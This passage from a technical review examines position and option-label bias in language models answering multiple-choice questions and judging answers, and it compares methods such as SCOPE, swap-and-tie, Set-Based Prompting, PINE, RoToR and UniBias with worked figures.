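Let Q be the number of tokens in the question and any background text, O the number in the options, and k the number of orders. The cost falls from k(Q + O) tokens to Q + kO, so the share saved is

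(k − 1)Q / [k(Q + O)].

Suppose the question has 60 tokens and the options have 40. Running 24 orders separately takes 2,400 tokens. With the stored question, it takes 60 + 24 × 40 = 1,020 tokens, which is 57.5% fewer but still about ten times as many as a single run. The method helps most when the question comes with a long text. With 1,000 more tokens of background, 24 orders would take less than twice as many tokens as one.

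In tests with three small models, the method saved between 36% and 55% of the tokens and between 84% and 95% of the running time. The paper's text gives token savings of over 90%, which doesn't match its table. On the tests with four options, running 24 orders with the method still took about 11 to 15 times as many tokens as one run. The time savings were larger than the token savings, probably because the software processes the orders as a batch.

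The next table gives accuracy in percent, first with one order and then with the average over up to 24.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-2 | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA (telecommunications) | 54.6 → 57.1 | 25.7 → 32.8 | 45.4 → 51.6 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 47.9 → 48.7 | 35.9 → 36.9 | 37.0 → 38.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.4 → 83.9 | 55.2 → 45.5 | 51.8 → 53.7 |
| QASC (school science, eight options) | 73.7 → 94.7 | 63.0 → 93.3 | 48.9 → 83.7 |

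Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 cases. The very large gains on QASC are uncertain because the paper gives two sets of starting scores. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy with one order is 89.5% for Qwen and 15.8% for Phi-2.

Phi-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by almost ten points. Averaging over several orders corrects a model that is right in most orders but wrong in the order used on the test. It also turns a right answer into a wrong one when the model finds the correct answer only in the original order, because the results from the other orders outweigh it.

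Guda and colleagues report that their permutation bias metric fell to zero for every model and benchmark. This follows from the metric's definition, since each option has only one average probability. With eight options, the result also depends on using the same 24 orders every time, because the final answer can still change if the software draws a new sample of orders for each request.

### Placing the correct answer where the model rarely guesses

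SCOPE leaves the model's answers alone and changes the test. Its first step is to measure the model's preference for each position with thousands of null prompts, which ask it to pick one of several meaningless strings of letters. If p_i is the share of choices that go to position i, the software puts the correct answer at position i with probability

q_i = (1/p_i) / Σ (1/p_j).

The software puts the correct answer more often in positions that the model rarely picks. It also tends to put the most similar wrong option far from the correct answer, and it replaces every label with a dash.

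Jeong and colleagues call the chance of guessing correctly from position alone the lucky rate. For n options it is

Σ p_i q_i = n / Σ (1/p_j) ≤ 1/n,

and it equals 1/n only if the model has no preference. Suppose a model that knows nothing picks the first of four positions 70% of the time and each other position 10% of the time. The correct answer then goes to the first position on only 4.5% of questions, and the model scores 12.7%, about half of what an unbiased guesser would get.

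SCOPE makes the test harder for a biased model than it needs to be. If the correct answer is equally likely to be in each of n positions, any guesser scores 1/n on average, however strong its preference. Ordinary random placement therefore already removes any advantage a biased model might get from an uneven answer key. Under SCOPE, two models with the same knowledge can get different scores because one is more biased. Some testers may want this penalty, but the score then mixes knowledge with bias.

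So SCOPE offsets the preference in the score but doesn't remove it from the model. It can't help with real decisions, because the tester has to know the correct answer to choose its position. It also assumes that the model shows the same preference on null prompts as on real questions, which is the weakness of content-free inputs described in the previous section.

In their main example, Jeong and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of 500 CommonsenseQA questions five times. The table shows how many questions fell into each group. "Voting" means a majority vote over ten random orders.

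| | Unchanged test | Voting | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right all five times | 337 | 389 | 398 |
| Right three or four times | 82 | 46 | 19 |
| Right once or twice | 47 | 32 | 24 |
| Wrong all five times | 34 | 33 | 59 |

The model's answers became more stable under SCOPE, but not more accurate. It was right at least three times on 417 questions, compared with 419 on the unchanged test and 435 with voting. The number that it always got wrong rose from 34 to 59. (The text of the paper describes a rise in consistently correct answers from 96 to 104, which disagrees with these counts.)

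The prompt was also the same in all five repeats, so they measure how often the model gives different answers to identical input, not whether it would choose the same option in another order. A swap test on the rearranged questions would check this more directly.

### Judging both answers in both orders

A judge that compares two answers needs only two runs to cover both orders. In their 2023 paper on MT-Bench, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues proposed that an answer should win only if the judge picks it in both orders, and that conflicting verdicts should count as a tie.

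This rule, often called swap-and-tie, produces fewer verdicts but more reliable ones. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs that each have a clear winner. It is right in both orders on 80, wrong in both on 5, and inconsistent on 15. A single pass in random order gets half of the inconsistent pairs right on average.

| | Right | Wrong | Ties | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
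| Single pass | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Swap-and-tie | 80 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 94% |

Every pair has a clear winner, so if the tester requires a decision, all 15 ties count as wrong and the judge seems to get worse by 7.5 points. If the tester can set undecided pairs aside, the share of wrong verdicts among the rest falls from 12.5% to about 6%. The same judge produces both results, so a paper that reports only the result for decided pairs should also report how many pairs it leaves out.

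Which figure matters depends on how the tester will use the verdicts. For training data, dropping 15 pairs to get cleaner labels may be worthwhile, but most of the dropped pairs are close comparisons, which the trained model may need to learn from. In a ranking where a tie counts as half a win, the better answers receive 80 + 7.5 = 87.5 points. A single pass in random order has the same expected total, so the second run reduces noise but doesn't change the average total. In a 2026 comparison discussed in the section on length and formatting, swap-and-tie lowered agreement on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, by 4 to 13 points.

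When the judge is weak, the rule leaves few verdicts other than ties. With the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described earlier as the judge, it would turn about three quarters of the MT-Bench pairs into ties.

The rule also has no effect on errors that don't depend on order. If a judge prefers the longer answer in both orders, the verdict counts as a consistent win.

In 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues instead averaged the judge's scores for each answer over the two orders and compared the averages. Suppose answer X gets 9 and Y gets 7 when X comes first, but X gets 7 and Y gets 8 when Y comes first. Swap-and-tie gives a tie, but averaging gives X 8 and Y 7.5, so X wins.

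If the judge adds a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes first, averaging the scores from both orders cancels it exactly, because each answer receives the bonus once. The bonus does not fully cancel if it varies or if a score is already at the top of the scale. Averaging keeps more verdicts than swap-and-tie, but the extra verdicts are only as reliable as the small score differences that decide them. In the example with 100 pairs, averaging would have to resolve at least 8 of the 15 inconsistent pairs correctly to do better than a single pass.

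### How much inconsistency remains to be resolved?

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses both orders to test judges without human labels. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and can choose either answer or declare a tie. This symmetrized protocol takes 30 verdicts per question, or 19,500 for one set of answers.

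A pair counts as consistent only if the second verdict is the mirror image of the first. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, the verdicts were inconsistent at these rates:

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.3% |

If the tester applied swap-and-tie to these verdicts, Llama could decide at most 23.8% of the pairs, and fewer if some of its consistent verdicts were ties. The rates are an upper limit on position bias, although Feng and colleagues describe them as position bias itself. A win in one order and a tie in the other counts as inconsistent, and so does a change caused by chance. The rates also don't show which position each judge favoured.

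SAGE has an easier set, in which the six answers come from models of very different ability, and a harder set, in which all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges were inconsistent about three times as often on the harder set. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep their preferences on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People also gave inconsistent verdicts, on up to 33.2% of pairs. Some of these answers may be about equally good, in which case a tie would be reasonable.

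A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders can still prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which leaves no valid ranking. SAGE counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce one. When judges first wrote their own criteria for a question, this count fell by 11.0% and inconsistency between orders fell by 16.1%. The criteria probably give the judge a fixed standard to apply to every pair, but most of the inconsistency remained.

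### Rubrics with several scores

A model acting as a judge can score answers one at a time, so their order can't affect the scores. It uses a rubric, a list that describes what each score means. But the scores on that list are also options, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that judges favour scores in certain positions on the list.

To cancel this preference, the paper averages the judge's scores over ten orders of the five-point list, five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and five of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Every score then appears twice in each position. Reversing the list alone isn't enough, because the score of 3 stays in the middle.

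With these balanced orders, an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, Gemma-3-27B chose the first position 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions almost evenly. Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale weakened the preference by about a third.

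Removing the preference didn't always bring the scores closer to human ratings. The paper measured the correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match, for six judges on two datasets. Using ten balanced orders gave clearly higher correlations than ten runs in the usual order in 8 of the 12 cases, and clearly lower ones in none. The largest gain was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval. Judges with a strong preference generally gained the most.

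A tester can get most of this benefit without using all ten orders. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%. Running the usual order ten times gave only 8%, because at a temperature of zero the judge produced nearly the same score each time. The orders also don't have to be exactly balanced.

The order of the rubric can also change which answer wins. When the judges scored four answers to the same prompt, the winner under the balanced orders differed from the winner under the usual order on 15% to 41% of prompts. Bias can't explain all of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120B had hardly any position preference and its winner still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. When several answers are about equally good, small differences in score can decide the winner.

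If a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as fluency, relevance and coherence, the order of these criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion to another place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Rotating the scores does not remove this effect, so the tester would also have to vary the order of the criteria.

### Removing the letters

Asking in several orders cancels a preference for a letter, but a tester can also remove the letters. Nowak and colleagues put an identical dash in front of every option and ask the model to repeat the full text of its choice. A program extracts that text. A small embedding model, which converts text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, then compares it with each option and selects the closest match. Testing one model on CommonsenseQA this way took only 3% longer than testing it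 with the usual letter format.

Unlike the cloze scoring described at the start, this protocol shows the model all the options and lets it reason before answering. It also accepts small changes in wording. But the options still appear in a dashed list, so position bias can remain, and Nowak and colleagues say they don't try to correct it.

They tested 13 open models in the original order and with the correct answer moved to each position. The next table compares the variance of a model's accuracy across these versions. A ratio of 1 means the new format made no difference, and a lower ratio means more stable accuracy. The ratios are geometric means over the models.

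| Benchmark | Variance ratio | Models with lower variance |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 | 12 of 13 |
| INCLUDE (four European languages) | 0.23 | 11 of 13 |
| ARC | 0.33 | 11 of 13 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.49 | 9 of 13 |
| MMLU-Pro (mostly ten options) | 0.99 | 7 of 13 |
| All five | 0.33 | |

Variance is a squared quantity, so a fall to a third means the typical spread in accuracy fell to about 57% of its original size. On MMLU-Pro, the test with the longest lists of options and so the one where position could matter most, the change made almost no difference on average.

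Much of the improvement on the other tests probably comes from the solved examples in the prompt. On every benchmark except GPQA, the researchers moved the correct answers in the examples to the same position as the correct answer in the test question. Models that copied this pattern could gain many points, as they did on NonsenseQA, and removing the letters made copying harder. GPQA is a fairer test of the format alone because its examples stayed the same, and the variance there fell by about half.

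The same problem makes it hard to measure how much the new format lowers accuracy. Averaged over the versions with moved answers, GPT-OSS-20B's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 82.7% to 72.3% with the new format. But in the original order, where the examples didn't reveal the answer's position, it fell only from 74.3% to 72.2%. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from removing a hint that the model shouldn't have had.

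On MMLU-Pro, removing the option letters lowered the same model's average from 54.8% to 42.8%, but its score in the original order only from 57.4% to 54.0%. Moving the correct answer therefore lowered the model's score far more without letters than with them. Gemma-3-12B's average rose from 49.2% to 55.6%, so the new format doesn't harm every model.

Jeong and colleagues report a much larger drop in accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.6% on their MMLU questions in the usual format, 67.1% without labels, 64.6% with shuffled options, and 23.8% with both changes. They conclude that the model had relied on shortcuts. It seems more likely that the scoring misread the model's answers, because a model without labels has to identify its choice in some other way. SCOPE also replaces the labels with dashes and rearranges the options, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered most questions correctly with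 both changes.

Matching answers by their text introduces errors. The matching program first looks for the words "answer is", which appeared in more than 90% of the responses from most models on MMLU-Pro. For one DeepSeek model, it found them in only 73% of responses and used the last sentence instead in 17%. If a model states its choice earlier and ends with a remark about another option, the program may select the wrong one.

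The comparison can also fail when two options have opposite meanings but share most of their words, such as "the pressure rises" and "the pressure falls", because an embedding model may place them close together. This isn't a problem if the model's answer copies an option exactly, but it may be if the answer is a paraphrase. Nowak and colleagues found little difference between several embedding models, but they tested them on CommonsenseQA, where the options are usually short and distinct, which makes it an easier test than long technical options would be.

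### Removing the options

The most direct way to keep option letters and positions from influencing a model's answer is to show it no options. In answer matching, the model answers the question in its own words, and another model or a program checks whether the response agrees with a reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues argue for this approach in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025).

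But the result depends on the matcher. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the matcher rejects 5% of the correct answers and accepts 2% of the wrong ones, the measured score is 57.8%. An error of this size would matter little if it were the same for every model, but a matcher may make more mistakes on long or unusual answers. Some models would then be at a disadvantage because of their writing style, rather than a preference for a letter that is less often correct.

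Free answers also test something different. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise it in a list or find it by ruling out the alternatives. Removing the options therefore removes more than the bias, and a drop in a model's score doesn't show how much the options' order had helped. If the real task is to choose from a fixed list, such as a set of diagnostic codes, a test without the list may be less relevant.

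Some questions make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is the smallest?", an example from Nowak and colleagues. They note that other questions have no single clear answer without a list of options. A tester has to rewrite these questions or leave them out, and either choice changes the benchmark. This is one reason they kept the list of options and changed only the labels and the form of the answer.

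A judge model has to see both answers to compare them, but it can instead score each one separately. This removes the order of the answers as a source of bias, but the judge no longer compares them directly, and the order in which the rubric lists the scores could still bias it.

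## Can the bias be removed by changing the model's internals?

The fixes described so far change the prompt, the number of runs or the output probabilities. With an open model, a developer can also change the network itself. Some methods stop the model from detecting the order of the options. Others find and switch off the parts of the network that push it towards a certain letter or position.

### Giving every option the same position

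A model gets the order of the options from positional encoding and causal attention. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) removes both sources of order information with Set-Based Prompting, which numbers every option from the same starting point. The table shows the position numbers for an invented question, "Which is largest?", with each word counted as one token.

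| Text | Ordinary prompt | Ordinary prompt, options reversed | Set-Based Prompting, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is largest? | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Malta | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| New Zealand | 5–6 | 7–8 | 4–5 |
| Papua New Guinea | 7–9 | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| Answer: | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The method also changes the attention mask so that the words of an option can attend to the question and to earlier words in the same option, but not to the other options. "Answer:" comes after the options and can attend to all of them.

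The proof that order no longer matters rests on how attention computes a token's new vector:

new vector of token i = Σ w_ij v_j,

with the sum taken over every token j that token i can use. The value v_j comes from token j's current vector, and the weight w_ij depends only on the vectors and positions of the tokens involved. If the options trade places in the prompt, "Zealand" keeps position 5 and can use the same tokens as before, so its sum doesn't change. The terms for "Answer:" may come in a different order, but they add up to the same total. Every token therefore leaves the first layer with the same vector as before, and the argument repeats for each later layer. At the end, the probabilities of the next token are identical for every order.

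The drawback is that the network can't process each option in light of the earlier ones, as an ordinary model can. It can compare the options only when it reaches the text after them. That may be enough for a list of countries, but it is less likely to be enough for two long chatbot answers.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Set-Based Prompting on GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of up to 13 billion parameters, with no additional training. They left out the option letters, put each option in quotation marks and compared the probabilities of the option texts. On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of every model except Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed within the range set by the normal and reversed orders. This is a generous standard, because the bottom of the range counts only questions answered correctly in both orders, and the top counts those answered correctly in either. They also ran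 several models on MMLU with the options in all 24 orders. With Set-Based Prompting, the Llama 2 models scored within or above the middle half of their results with ordinary prompting, but Llama 3 did as badly as in its worst order. The method needs slightly less computation than ordinary prompting because it skips the attention between options.

*RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) later reported a much larger loss. Set-Based Prompting lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU from 68.3% to 31.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This test scored the letters A to D instead of the option texts and used a newer model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Set-Based Prompting is proven to make the output independent of option order, but that is of little use if the model can't process the new layout well.

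One likely reason for the losses is that tokens in the same input never share a position number during ordinary training. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, therefore fine-tuned a model on prompts in this format. They report higher accuracy on MMLU, and also on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, which they used to test how well the training carried over to other questions.

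### Set-LLM: training the network for the new layout

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) combines training with changes to position numbering and attention. It numbers the tokens of each option from the same starting point and blocks attention between options. It also removes the causal mask from the prompt, so the question's tokens can use the options that follow. Information can then pass from one option to the question in one layer and from the question to another option in the next, which lets the network compare options indirectly.

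Blocking attention between the options also stops the model from mixing up their words. Suppose one prompt contains the facts "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another contains "Paris is awful" and "London is great". If the two facts shared position numbers and every word could attend to every other, the model couldn't tell the prompts apart, because both have the same words in the same positions. With the block, words in one fact can't attend to words in the other, so the model can tell which city is "great". For Gemma 2B, a small Google model, adding the block raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 51.3% to 57.8%.

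Egressy and Stühmer trained five models on about 10,000 general instructions and then on each benchmark's own training questions. They trained ordinary versions of the models the same way. The next table gives percent accuracy on ARC-Challenge. A question counts in the "every order" column only if the model answered it correctly in all 24 orders.

| Model | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, every order | Ordinary, vote over 24 orders | Set-LLM |
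|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5 | 64.3 | 85.6 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6 | 21.9 | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 64.5 | 85.3 | 84.1 |

Set-LLM needs only one column because it gives the same answer whatever the order of the options. Across four benchmarks, it beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons and the vote's accuracy in 16. On ARC-Challenge, the smallest models gained the most, while the vote did better than Set-LLM for the three larger ones. Egressy and Stühmer used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

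The researchers also trained Gemma 2B on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the other three. Set-LLM had the best accuracy in 10 of those 12 tests, so its advantage carried over to benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. All of these tests were multiple choice, so they don't show how well it would judge long answers.

Once trained, Set-LLM adds almost no running time. Gemma 2B took 365 seconds to answer the ARC-Challenge questions with Set-LLM and 358 seconds without it, while the vote took 8,621 seconds. Egressy and Stühmer ran all the tests with 32-bit numbers, instead of the 16-bit numbers they had used in training, to avoid differences caused by rounding. A computer rounds its results as it adds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the differences build up over many layers. Using 32-bit numbers takes more computation, but the comparison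 doesn't show this because the ordinary models used them too.

### PINE: letting the options see each other

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that lets the model use the content of the other options when it processes each one. PINE needs no training, but it has to assign positions to the options without relying on their order in the prompt.

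When the network processes an option, PINE treats that option as the last one, because in training a token always came after every other token it could attend to. It then ranks the other options by relevance and places the most relevant one closest. It measures relevance by the attention between two options, calculated without positional encoding and adjusted for their length, so the result depends only on content. PINE also ranks the options by relevance for the tokens that come after them. None of these steps uses the original order, so changing that order doesn't change the output.

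Wang and colleagues tested PINE on judges using RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A judge that sees each pair in random order should score about halfway between its scores with the better answer always first and always second. The table compares this midpoint with PINE's score on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Midpoint | PINE |
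|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

The paper reports gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases because it compares PINE with a run in which the answers were shuffled. Llama-3-8B scored 65.3% in that run, lower than in either fixed order, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit. Compared with the midpoint, PINE raised the scores of three of these judges by about 4 to 6 points and two by less than a point, but lowered Qwen1.5-72B's score by 7 points. On the full benchmark, which also covers chat and safety, every judge in the table except Qwen1.5-72B scored within 1.5 points of its midpoint when using PINE.

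The same experiments show that a judge performs worse when it can't compare the answers directly. Parallel Context Windows, an older method, gives the answers the same positions and blocks attention between them, much like Set-Based Prompting. With this method, Llama-3-8B scored 56.5% on the reasoning questions, 17 points lower than with PINE.

PINE roughly doubled the running time for judging pairs, so it took about as long as asking in both orders. Wang and colleagues also tried combining the results from both orders. Llama-3-8B scored 69.0% on the reasoning questions with that method and 73.4% with PINE. When the prompt contained 20 documents instead of two answers, PINE increased the running time about eightfold, though the researchers hadn't optimised their code.

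### RoToR: one order for the whole network

PINE can rank the options differently for every token after them, in every layer and attention calculation. Yoon and colleagues argue that this reordering takes the network far from the conditions it was trained under. The ranking can also produce ties, and the original order can then affect the result again. In a test with 30 documents, an average of only 17.3 of the 30 relevance values were distinct, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to separate close values.

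The RoToR method sorts the options once, for example alphabetically, and uses that order throughout the network. Each option still has to come last when the network processes it, so RoToR rotates the list to put it there.

| Text being processed | Order of the options |
|---|---|
| Lille | Lyon, Nice, Paris, Lille |
| Lyon | Nice, Paris, Lille, Lyon |
| Nice | Paris, Lille, Lyon, Nice |
| Paris | Lille, Lyon, Nice, Paris |
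| Text after the options | Lille, Lyon, Nice, Paris |

RoToR needs no training. It took 10% less time than PINE on MMLU and 43% less with 30 documents. It was also better at finding an answer among many documents. When the answer was in the first of 30 documents, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 55.6% without changes, 54.2% with PINE and 59.2% with RoToR. But both methods lowered its accuracy on MMLU.

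| Method | Usual order | Reversed order | Average of the 23 other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 64.8% | 65.5% |
| Set-Based Prompting | 31.1% | 33.0% | 31.6% |
| PINE | 64.8% | 63.3% | 63.6% |
| RoToR | 63.2% | 62.6% | 62.8% |

RoToR also shows why invariance doesn't guarantee neutrality. Sorting the options alphabetically before writing the prompt makes a model's answer independent of their original order. This takes little computation and works even with a closed model. But if the model favours the first position, it will favour whichever option comes first alphabetically, and a swap test won't reveal this because the sorting undoes every swap.

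RoToR has a milder version of the same problem, since the model always uses the sorted order of the options when it processes the text after them. When Yoon and colleagues reversed the alphabetical sort, the Llama model's score changed by up to 2.5 points in the tests with 20 documents. Set-Based Prompting and Set-LLM avoid this problem by giving all the options the same starting position.

### A preference for "A" can remain

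These methods make the output independent of an option's position, but not of its letter. Suppose the options are "A. Paris", "B. Lyon", "C. Nice" and "D. Lille", and each keeps its letter when it moves. A model that always answers "A" will choose Paris in every order, so it is order-invariant. If an ordinary shuffle then produces "A. Lille", the model will choose Lille. The proof of invariance doesn't cover this case, because changing the letter changes the option's text.

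For this reason, Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbering from one of their benchmarks, and the main tests of Set-Based Prompting did not label the options with letters or numbers. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues put numbers back for 20 MMLU subjects, accuracy improved, but the guarantee no longer held.

Letters probably also explain why Set-Based Prompting's scores in the MMLU table change with the order of the options, even though the method is provably invariant. Letters cause a further problem for RoToR, because an alphabetical sort puts the options back in the order A, B, C, D if the letter is part of the sorted text. To remove a letter preference as well, a tester would have to leave out the letters, subtract a label prior or average over several assignments of letters to options.

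### When the order carries meaning

The methods all assume that the order of the options doesn't matter. "None of the above" breaks this assumption because its meaning depends on what comes before it. Set-Based Prompting also prevents the model from using the other options when it processes this one, so it has to work out whether "none of the above" is correct while processing the text after the options. "Both A and B" refers to other options by letter, so it becomes meaningless if the letters are removed.

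Options that form a sequence, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, are a milder case. Each number means the same thing in any position, but a sorted list may be easier to use. Yoon and colleagues note that many MMLU questions are sensitive to order. In the usual order, RoToR scored 5.1 points below the original Llama model. But the original model lost 2.8 points on average when its options were reordered, so about half of RoToR's gap may come from losing an order that was helpful or that the model had memorized in training.

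Yoon and colleagues propose Selective Routing to handle both kinds of question. It runs the original model and the RoToR version, adds 0.2 to the original model's highest answer probability, and compares the result with RoToR's highest probability. The answer with the higher value is used. If the original model gives B a probability of 0.55 and RoToR gives C 0.70, the answer is B, because 0.55 + 0.2 is 0.75.

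With Selective Routing, the Llama model scored 68.5% in the usual order and 65.7% on average in the others, almost the same as the original model. The standard deviation of its accuracy across orders fell only from 1.0 to 0.9 points. Routing seems to recover the lost accuracy mainly by returning to the original model's answers, which also brings back most of the sensitivity to order. It also requires running both versions of the model on every question.

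A simpler solution might be to treat only the ordinary options as a set and put "none of the above" after them, where the model can interpret it using all of them. It would always come last, though, so a preference for the last option could still affect the answer.

### UniBias: masking the biased parts

Instead of hiding the order, a developer can try to find the parts of the network that create the preference. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, look for them in two places. Each attention layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and adds up their results. The feed-forward layer that follows adds a weighted sum of stored vectors,

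Σ m_i v_i,

where the vectors v_i are the same for every prompt and only the weights m_i change. To find out how a stored vector affects the answer, UniBias multiplies it by the matrix that the model uses at the end to calculate a score for each token. This gives the amount that the vector adds to the scores for "A", "B", "C" and "D".

UniBias runs the model on a sample of questions without using the correct answers, and marks a vector as biased if it meets three conditions:

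- It has a strong effect on the answer labels, which UniBias measures by adding up their scores.
- It favours some labels over others, so their scores are far from the average. (The formula in the paper adds up plain deviations from the average, which always gives zero, so it presumably means their absolute size.)
- Its weight hardly changes from question to question. UniBias measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the weight by its average.

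Suppose two stored vectors both raise the score of "A" more than the others. Over three questions, the first has weights of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and the second has weights of 0.1, 1.9 and 4.0. Both average 2.0, but the ratio in the third condition is 0.04 for the first and 0.80 for the second. The first vector pushes the model towards "A" by about the same amount whatever the question, so UniBias would mask it. The second vector's weight varies with the question, and the vector may be helping the model find the right answer.

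UniBias applies the same three conditions to each attention head, using the head's output at the last token before the answer. It then masks the selected heads and vectors, which removes their contribution to the result. It sets the cut-off values for the conditions by searching over possible settings.

In Llama-2 7B, Zhou and colleagues found that on the ARC questions the stored vectors together favoured "A", and one attention head favoured the first option regardless of which answer was correct, even after the options changed order. In an ordinary list, "A" is the first option, so the two preferences reinforce each other. This is evidence that a single model can have both a label bias and a position bias, and it is more direct than a change in accuracy.

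Masking a vector with a nearly constant weight is similar to subtracting a fixed prior, as PriDe does, and has the same limitation. If a head favours the first option on some questions and the last on others, it could fail the third condition and stay active. Masking also changes the input to all later layers, so its side effects are harder to predict than those of correcting the final probabilities.

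### Pruning weights, and what else it might damage

Bias Node Pruning, a method by Choi and colleagues (2025), sets some weights to zero in the model's last layer, which turns the final vector into token scores. To choose the weights, it compares the final vectors from option orders in which the model answers correctly with those from orders in which it answers incorrectly, and selects the weights through which the difference most affects the scores. This requires questions with known answers. Choi and colleagues report less bias and higher accuracy in three open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

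Weights that contribute to a preference for "A" may also be useful in other tasks. Zhou and colleagues report that UniBias improved results on 12 datasets, but in those tasks the model predicts one of a fixed set of labels. To find out whether a masked model can still write, summarise or program as well as before, a developer would need to test it on such tasks before and after the change. The biased parts that Zhou and colleagues describe are also from a model with only 7 billion parameters, and the same search might give different results in a much larger one.

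*Breaking Down Bias* (2025) used pruning to reduce bias in how a model treats people, which is a different problem from selection bias. Pruning tailored to a particular type of prompt almost eliminated the measured bias, while more general pruning removed only part of it. The study found no universal "bias neuron". If selection bias works in a similar way, a developer may have to search again for what to prune with each new task or prompt format.

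Users of closed models can't make any of these internal changes, because they have no access to the weights, the attention mask or the position numbers. But they can use Auxiliary Option Injection, which Choi and colleagues pair with pruning, because it only changes the prompt. It adds an "I don't know" option, which is ignored when choosing the answer. If the model gives A 30%, B 25%, C 10%, D 5% and "I don't know" 30%, the answer is A, the most probable of the original four.

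Ignoring the extra "I don't know" option doesn't change the ranking of the others, so any benefit must come from how including it in the prompt affects their probabilities. If a service returns only text and the model replies "I don't know", the user can't see which answer was next most probable and has to ask again or count the question as unanswered.

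## Can training make a model ignore order?

A developer who can retrain a model can try to train it to ignore the order of the options, so that it needs to run only once on each later question. Training methods differ mainly in what they reward. The simplest methods reward the right answer, whatever order the options are in. Others also reward the model for giving the same answer when the options are reordered.

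### Shuffled and swapped examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model prompts with known answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. If the correct answer is at C in most of the examples, favouring C helps the model reproduce the known answers. Once the options are shuffled, favouring C no longer helps on average.

JudgeLM, the 2023 judge model trained on GPT-4's verdicts, applied the same idea to pairs of answers. Its swap augmentation exchanges the two answers in a training example, along with their target scores. Other developers include every pair in both orders, which doubles the training set, or include each pair once, with the better answer first in half of the examples.

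All these versions treat each order as a separate example, so training never compares the two verdicts. A judge that is right on 70% of pairs in each order could be right in both orders on 40% to 70% of them.

Balancing the order also can't make up for other problems with the examples. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, fine-tuned the judge CompassJudger-7B on balanced examples with reasoning written by the larger Llama-3.1-70B. On JudgeBench, the judge's consistency fell from 68.9% to 62.9%, and the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders fell from 49.1% to 42.9%. They suggest that Llama's text was too unlike the judge's own and that Llama's ability limited what the judge could learn. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) also warns that fine-tuning on reordered examples can lower accuracy.

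### Learning from wrong answers and from averages

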